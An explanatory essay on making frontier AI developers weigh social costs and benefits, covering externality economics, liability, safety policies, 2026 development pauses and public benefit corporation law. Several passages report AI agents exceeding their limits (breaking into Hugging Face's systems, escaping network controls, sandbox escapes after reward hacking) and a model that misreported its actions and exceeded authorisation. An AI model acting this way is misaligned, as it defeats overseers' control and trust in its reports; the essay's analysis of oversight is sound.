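# Making AI Developers Weigh Society's Risks and Benefits: Company Structure, Liability, Insurance, Regulation and Tax

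## Why do AI developers not bear the full costs and benefits of what they do?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide when to release a model, how long to test it first and how much to spend on safeguards. They have strong reasons to focus on their own revenue, costs and legal exposure, but many of the consequences of these decisions reach people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision and does not affect the decision-maker's own gains or losses. A company internalises an externality when it bears the cost or receives the benefit itself, or decides as if it did. Voluntary safety policies, unusual company structures, lawsuits, insurance, regulation and taxes can all push developers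 to do this.

Externalities can be negative or positive. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital and its patients is a negative externality. If researchers use the same model to find a drug, a patient who recovers because of it gets a positive one and pays the model's developer nothing for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described both kinds in its October 2026 filing for a public share offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that it hopes to cure diseases and raise productivity across the economy.

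In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 outside experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, but gave developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsibility for addressing them.

### Pigou, Coase and the trouble with bargaining

The standard account comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society, and observed that businesses generally care only about their own yield. Smoke from a factory chimney dirties the washing and damages the buildings of a whole town, but the factory's owner pays for none of it. A well-placed lighthouse helps ships, but nobody can conveniently collect a toll from them. Pigou thought the most important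 unpaid benefits came from research and invention, because the gains soon pass to the public as lower prices. He proposed that the state tax activities that do uncharged harm and pay bounties on those that do unpaid good, with direct control where the effects were too intertwined for taxes or bounties to work, as in town planning. When a better machine forces down the prices that owners of older machines can charge, however, customers gain what those owners lose, so Pigou reasoned that society as a whole does not lose. By the same reasoning, a developer does not create an externality merely because its model takes business from older software.

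Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the habit of asking only how to restrain whoever does the damage. Restraining a factory harms its owner, so the choice is between two harms. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he adds the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer will offer the rancher up to $3 not to add the steer, and turning down $3 costs the rancher as much as paying it. The herd ends up the same size either way, and the law affects only which of them is richer. Medema (2020) gives the modern version of this result, the Coase theorem: if people are rational and can transact at no cost, they will use resources efficiently however the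 law first distributes the rights.

Coase called costless bargaining very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought economists overrated regulation, but that it might well do better than bargaining where smoke affects a great many people. Bargaining is much harder for AI than for smoke, because the people at risk from a frontier model may include everyone alive, and people not yet born, who cannot sign a contract. Hardly any of them know which release endangers them or by how much. Each would also do best to let the others pay for a safer release, since they would benefit from it anyway. Coase's other solution was for one owner to hold all the affected land and weigh the effects of each field on the next without any bargaining. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, uses a similar image in *Suing Labs for AI Risk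 with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, when he says he wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world. Since they don't own it, something else has to make them that cautious.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a new model, and that the release would give other people a further $15 billion of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. The release would also carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of harm to others. The expected cost of that harm (probability times size) is $20 billion. But the developer could pay at most $1 trillion before it had nothing left, so its own expected cost is only $1 billion.

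The release is worth 10 + 15 − 20 = $5 billion to society, including the developer, and 10 − 1 = $9 billion to the developer alone. So far, both would choose to release.

Suppose the developer could halve this risk by spending $3 billion on a precaution, perhaps some months of extra testing and stronger safeguards. This would save society $10 billion of expected harm, well over what it costs, but the developer would save only $0.5 billion and so declines. If eight billion people split the cost equally, each would pay about 38 cents and be spared $1.25 of expected harm. Nearly everyone ought to accept that trade, but nobody is in a position to arrange it.

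If the risk is 1 in 500 instead, the expected harm doubles to $40 billion. The release then harms society on balance, but the developer still makes a large profit.

| Risk before the precaution | Precaution | Net value to society | Net value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | No | +$5 billion | +$9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | +$12 billion | +$6.5 billion |
| 1 in 500 | No | −$15 billion | +$8 billion |
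| 1 in 500 | Yes | +$2 billion | +$6 billion |

### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) distinguishes between how carefully people do something risky and how much of it they do, including whether they do it at all. In this table, a developer that turns down the $3 billion precaution takes too little care, and one that releases a model that ought to stay unreleased does too much of the risky activity.

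The row for 1 in 500 without the precaution shows both failures, since the precaution would turn society's loss into a small gain. At 1 in 250, the expected harm is $40 billion even with the precaution, and society loses $18 billion from the release, yet a developer that took the precaution would still gain $5 billion by going ahead. This matters for the choice of remedy because a company that escapes liability by taking reasonable care, as it does under negligence law, has no reason to count the harm that remains.

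Developers can also do too little. A safer model might carry a 1-in-10,000 risk, and so $2 billion of expected harm, and bring others the same $15 billion of benefit, but lose the developer $1 billion. A tool for diagnosing diseases of poor countries might look like this. Society would gain $12 billion overall, but the developer would shelve the model because it would lose money.

### How much weight the figures can bear

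None of these figures is an estimate. The host of AXRP says US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $20 trillion corresponds to about two million deaths. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as one involving losses such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion. On average, their panel gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such an outcome within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. They caution that such averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. These numbers are for different outcomes over different periods, and they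 concern AI in general, so none of them can be validly converted into a risk for one release.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause does not resolve disagreement about how likely that harm is. A developer that sincerely puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 will calculate that the precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm, and will refuse to spend $3 billion on it even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Tiny probabilities of the worst outcomes can also dominate the calculation. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, four times the expected harm in the example.

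### The judgment-proof problem

Much of the gap in the example comes from the $1 trillion ceiling on what the developer can pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything in both cases. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

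In symbols, let *x* be the cost of the care taken, *p(x)* the probability of an accident (which falls as *x* rises), *L* the loss if one happens, and *y* the injurer's assets, with *y* smaller than *L*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. An injurer who has to pay for any accident he causes, and who cares only about his average result, will minimise *x* + *p(x)y* instead. The decision whether to act at all goes wrong in the same way: he goes ahead whenever his benefit exceeds *x* + *p(x)y*, though he ought to compare it with *x* + *p(x)L*. (Shavell has no unpaid benefits to others in his model. In the AI example they belong on society's side of the comparison.)

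Shavell proved that an injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level care increases with assets. The example has a single threshold because there is only one precaution to buy. That precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, so it is worth $3 billion to the developer only if the developer has at least $6 trillion to lose.

Low assets also weaken the motive to insure. If the man with $30,000 insured himself fully against a $100,000 loss, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would not otherwise have to pay. For the developer in the example, the share is 95%. Shavell found that low assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful he was. MacMinn (2002) replied in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison depends on whether care costs money, as it clearly does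 for an AI company.

A ceiling of $1 trillion is probably too high. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than that, but a company's market value rests largely on its future profits, which would be unlikely to survive a catastrophe it caused. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the suppliers would presumably claim alongside the victims. If $131 billion is the true ceiling, the expected cost to the developer falls from $1 billion to $131 million. Insurance would not add much, since Weil understands that the largest policies cover around $10 billion. He also points to harms for which nobody could collect anything, because the courts had stopped working or everyone was dead. As he told AXRP, a developer that destroyed the world would destroy itself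 too, but the loss it felt would be smaller than the loss of eight billion people and everyone who might have come after them.

### Four ways to change the decision

The developer in the example has correctly weighed its own costs and benefits. Its decision will change only if someone changes those costs and benefits or changes who makes the decision.

Changing who makes a company's decisions doesn't change what the company gains or loses financially from each choice. Directors who had to count the $15 billion of benefit and $20 billion of expected harm to other people, as well as the company's own gains and losses, would take the precaution and then release the model. That would cost the company $2.5 billion of expected gain. Its shareholders might resent the loss, and its rivals might not take the same precaution.

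Charging for harm, through lawsuits, compulsory insurance or a tax, works on the company's self-interest instead. A developer that really had to pay the whole $20 trillion would think the $3 billion precaution cheap. But making developers pay for all the harm they do, with no credit for the benefits to others, can make them too cautious. Even with the precaution, this developer would face $10 billion of expected harm, which would cancel out its $10 billion of earnings. It would expect to lose the $3 billion spent on the precaution, so it would withhold a release worth $12 billion to society.

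A government can also require precautions. A regulator that enforces the $3 billion measure gets the extra safety even if the developer has few assets, but it has to know which measure to require. Weil doubts that governments know this yet, and thinks the leading developers don't either. Shavell adds that a company that only has to follow safety rules still doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

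The remaining option is to pay the developer, through a subsidy or some other arrangement, for good that it does and cannot charge for. Rewards alone encourage dangerous releases as well as safe ones. If the developer were also charged in full for harm, a $15 billion reward would bring its net gain after taking the precaution to 10 + 15 − 3 − 10 = $12 billion, the same as society's.

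## Do reputation and voluntary safety policies restrain developers?

A developer has several reasons to be careful besides the threat of lawsuits. Customers who trust a model with their code or medical records can leave after one bad accident, and so can investors. Engineers who think their employer is reckless can move to a rival. A large enough catastrophe would also harm the people who run the company and their families. Some sceptics of stronger liability law argue that a company like Microsoft already fears being blamed for a billion-dollar accident, and that the prospect of a lawsuit would add little to its incentive to be careful.

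This argument is convincing for accidents that a company would survive. Suppose there is a 1-in-4 chance that a model will break into other firms' computers and do $1 billion of damage, and that the scandal would cost its developer $20 billion in lost business. The developer's expected loss is $5 billion, so it would be willing to spend $3 billion on prevention, although the expected loss to outsiders is only $250 million. Concern for its reputation would lead the developer to spend more on prevention than the harm to others would justify.

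For catastrophes, however, reputation is not enough to make the precaution in the worked example pay for itself. The developer can lose at most $1 trillion, including the value of its reputation. Angry customers might ruin it before any court did, but its maximum loss would be the same. It would need to have $6 trillion at stake before the $3 billion precaution paid for itself. Fear for the staff's own lives doesn't close this $5 trillion gap. If the company had 5,000 employees and the catastrophe killed them all, valuing each life at $10 million would add $50 billion. Closing the gap would require valuing each life at $1 billion.

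Reputation could do much more before an accident. The precaution costs the developer a net $2.5 billion, or 0.25% of $1 trillion. If skipping it would drive away customers, investors and staff worth more than that, the developer would take the precaution. But outsiders would have to know which precautions a careful company takes and whether this company took them. Developers publish safety policies partly to tell them.

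### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Anthropic (2026) describes the idea as an if-then commitment, under which the company must add stricter safeguards if a model can do some specified dangerous thing.

The company first defines which model capabilities it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help,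 or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

Staff then test the model. Experts at OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to apply the matching safeguards. For weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), checks on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model.

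At Anthropic, subject experts write a risk report, separate internal reviewers criticise it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

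Testing is probably the weakest step. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

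### Making the policy hold inside the company

The people who decide on a release usually gain from it, so companies try to give some information or power to people who gain less. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, want OpenAI to end that power. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

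Internal auditors check whether managers follow the company's own rules, and ideally report to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were safe. It published the lapses it found in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded to the late tests by extending the permitted interval from three months to six.

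Whistleblower channels help when managers would prefer not to know about a problem. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to more than one recipient, and the board gets a summary every quarter. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

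A company could also tie executives' pay to safety, though none of the seven governance measures in Anthropic's policy does so. In the worked example, a developer avoids catastrophe 99.95% of the time if it takes the precaution and 99.9% of the time if it doesn't, so a bonus for a year without catastrophe would reward both choices almost equally. The bonus would have to depend on the precaution itself, and someone other than the executives would have to judge whether they had taken it properly. Holding pay back for several years helps with harm that comes to light slowly, but executives, like companies, can't lose more than they have.

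### Do companies keep their promises?

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models, reporting their limits and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

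Companies did well where the promise also helped to sell the product: all 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting weights. The average on weights was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its figures for individual companies fit the lower number.)

Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything, because careful companies might have done the same without them.

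The Future of Life Institute's index addresses the harder question of whether the companies do enough. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators against absolute standards. They used public material and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Four points is an A and two is a C. The 2025 column comes from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
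|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | not scored | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so small changes in the scores mean little. It also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its graders are prominent critics of the industry. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The contrast between the columns is still informative, because OpenAI kept most of its White House promises, as far as the public record shows, but the experts gave it a C. The Future of Life Institute's two-page scorecard has no grade above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to avoid catastrophes on the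 largest scale.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. Otherwise it may continue, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever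 it chooses.

Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. On the third, it cited the research organisation RAND, which found in a report that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was not currently possible. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

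The index's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies used to promise to release systems only with suitable safeguards, but now plan to release them even if that is demonstrably unsafe.

Anthropic may well be right that it can't meet the highest standard alone. But the old pledge was meant for exactly that situation, in which a company that could not make its model safe was supposed to stop. Every developer can also argue that its rivals would continue without it, and if they all act on that argument, none of them will stop.

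Anthropic says it built better classifiers to comply with the old policy, and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3, the strictest set of safeguards it had defined in detail. This is good evidence that a voluntary policy can change what a developer does, although it comes from the developer. Anthropic also says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It changed the policy before the pledge could require something much more expensive, and the board could do this because the policy is the company's own. The change seems to have done limited damage to its reputation, since the index still ranked it first five months later.

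### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down that summer after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

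The need to contain its own models best explains OpenAI's first steps. OpenAI had just learned that its test environments leaked, and nothing in its account suggests that a threshold in its policy triggered the response. The policy explains more of what happened on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That day it extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools and stopped work that did not meet the stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

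Publicity and law may have mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Members of Congress were calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, and that expense continues after a pause ends. The delay was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and reports that only a small group of testers got the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it never attacked the surrounding systems in a test where the older GPT-5.6 Sol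 tried to do so 56% of the time. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation.

Anthropic insisted in mid-August that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk reinforcement learning. Like OpenAI, it paused after its models had misbehaved on the live internet, and it used the time to build monitors and better isolate its tests.

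Anthropic's decisions in the spring are better evidence of restraint without public pressure. In April, before any of those incidents became public, the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including ways to earn a reward by cheating. It later trained a model on 80 faulty environments to test their effects. In simulations, the model escaped its sandbox and attacked other systems.

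Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Gizmodo notes that this began around the time Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the hacking risk. That decision presumably reduced its sales. The rest of the spring work also had clear private benefits, because faulty tasks produce worse models and Anthropic's security team feared that well-resourced attackers would try to steal Mythos. In the August post, Anthropic did not say that its scaling policy required any of these steps.

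On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took much longer than the policy allowed. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further protections.

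### The shelved release

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

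Internal safety standards explain this decision better than they explain the emergency measures in July, because the model failed tests that OpenAI had chosen to apply. But the model's faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. A release would also have been embarrassing, because earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Legal pressure may also have contributed, since a spokesperson defended the company's approach by promising to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry.

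OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned and the chance to present it at its annual developer conference the next day. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before, and that more were coming soon. The developer in the worked example would give up $10 billion by withholding its model, but OpenAI could keep much of the business by selling customers a different one.

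## Can a company's legal form make its directors weigh the public?

Anthropic could weaken its pledge to pause because it was company policy, which the board was free to rewrite. Directors' legal duties are harder to change because they come from state law and the company's charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. PBC law allows directors to buy the $3 billion precaution in the worked example, but it does much less to make them buy it.

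### What ordinary directors can already do

Delaware law governs many large American companies. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only as far as this benefits stockholders financially. In practice, directors have more discretion than this rule suggests, because judges seldom second-guess a board. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes a case in which a family company's board suspended and then fired its chief executive. The court upheld the decision because the directors had acted in good faith and with a rational business purpose.

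An ordinary board could therefore buy the precaution in the worked example, as long as it believed, and could argue, that an accident might drive away customers or bring harsher regulation. The directors would have a weaker case if they conceded that the precaution would cost shareholders $2.5 billion overall and that they were buying it only to protect strangers.

Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, from a 1986 case, they must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and judges look harder at how they ran the sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much money that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of an ordinary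 AI developer would have the same problem if a reckless rival offered a very high price.

### What the PBC statute adds

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Reducing a harm counts as a benefit. Directors must balance this benefit, stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects, which for a frontier developer could be almost everyone.

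The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these interests. In the worked example, the precaution costs shareholders $2.5 billion and spares other people $9.5 billion of expected harm for which the developer would never pay. If directors counted a dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents, they would value that benefit at $0.95 billion and reject the precaution, and they could still say that they had balanced the interests.

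They would also be hard to challenge. The statute treats directors as having met their duties to stockholders and the company if their balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director's decision self-interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance are not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally under the rules that let companies shield directors from damages.

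People outside the company can't enforce the duty, because the statute says directors owe them none. Stockholders can sue to enforce it only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. Listing the company lowers the threshold to $2 million, so Anthropic's planned share offering will allow many more investors to sue. But an investor who sued for more caution would usually be asking the company to make less money.

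Every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company has to publish the statement or have an outsider certify its performance only if its charter or bylaws require it.

### The first court decision

On 29 July 2026, a Delaware court ruled directly for the first time on the duties PBC directors owe, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It was running short of cash, and its debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January 2025. Two lenders, which already owned about 25% of its stock, offered new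 money in return for the option to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to about 85%.

Other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved the deal, arguing that it hadn't looked hard enough for a better one. The judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, held that directors who must balance three interests can't also have a duty simply to get the best price, so Revlon doesn't apply to them. He left open whether courts should examine sales of PBCs more strictly in some other way. He dismissed the claim because the stockholders had complained only about money and never alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about MPower's public benefit or the other people affected.

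PBC directors can therefore turn down a high bid from a buyer they consider dangerous, which is an improvement on the position Gadinis described. The ruling is less helpful to anyone who wants courts to enforce directors' duty to weigh the public's interests. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because nobody had properly accused them of failing to balance, and the record did not affirmatively show that they had done so.

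### Why the duty rarely decides a release

Suppose a PBC's directors buy the precaution and an investor sues over the $2.5 billion. The statute protects them if they have read the evidence and have no conflict of interest. At a risk of 1 in 250, even a careful release would harm society on balance, and the statute would also protect them if they withheld the model and gave up $5 billion of expected profit.

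Suppose the same directors release the model without the precaution at a risk of 1 in 500, which costs society $15 billion. They have read the risk report, but they sincerely believe the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and that delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients. Since nobody can measure the risk precisely, a person of sound judgment could agree with them. The statute would probably protect this decision too.

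A board that never looked at the evidence would be more exposed to legal challenge, so the duty may at least make directors ask for a risk report and record their discussion of it. But this depends on the decision reaching them, and Anthropic's board usually hears about release decisions after they are made. Its directors may therefore do no balancing of their own before a particular release.

### Did directors protect others when the law allowed it?

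The best evidence comes from constituency statutes, older laws in many American states that allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as stockholders. Supporters hoped directors would use this freedom when selling a company, because a new owner might cut jobs or close plants, and the contracts of the people affected often wouldn't protect them.

Bebchuk, Castiel and Tallarita (2020), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained*, concluded that over two decades these laws "utterly failed" to help the people they were meant for. The fuller study, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in which such a statute applied. The companies' leaders had won gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but generally no protection for anyone else. A small minority of the deals included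 some protection, most of which the researchers judged cosmetic.

The study can't show what the same leaders would have done without the statutes, but protection was so rare that the statutes could not have increased it much. The study is weaker evidence about PBCs, because a PBC's directors must consider other people, while constituency statutes only permit directors to do so. A PBC's founders and investors have also chosen the form, and may have picked directors who believe in its purpose. Private equity sales are also an unusually hard test, since the shareholders are cashing out and many of the leaders are about to leave.

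But the people these laws are meant to benefit have no right to enforce them. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) emphasises this weakness in constituency statutes, and Delaware's PBC statute shares it. Under both, the public has to rely on shareholders and on the directors' own consciences.

Listed PBCs offer little evidence either way. According to Boston 25 News, listed PBCs such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems are all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. None of these businesses has to decide whether to give up billions of dollars to reduce a small risk of catastrophe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

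### Changing who appoints the directors

Courts will rarely overrule a PBC's directors, so who chooses them matters a great deal. In an ordinary company or a simple PBC, the shareholders choose them. Founders can keep control by holding shares with extra votes, but this protects the public only as long as the founders want to protect it.

A nonprofit can instead control the company. OpenAI announced that its for-profit business would become a PBC controlled by its nonprofit, a structure that Fortune (2025) described as unique among AI companies. Delaware's attorney general said that the arrangement she negotiated "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). Giving safety and security primacy goes beyond the balancing in the PBC statute. At Anthropic, trustees elect some of the directors through a special share that has votes but no financial value.

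In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes. A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can take over the company unless the foundation agrees to sell. The foundation still depends on the company's profits to pay for its grants. Research on Danish foundation-controlled companies has mostly measured their survival and financial performance. A patient owner may well spend more to avoid an accident that would ruin the company, but being patient is no reason for it to count harm beyond what the company could pay for.

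### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to keep some independence by contract. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reports that before the sale the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board, though its three founders were rumoured to be members.

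DeepMind's managers later asked for more, including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its own AI division. Once sold, DeepMind could get a new structure only if its owner agreed to give up control.

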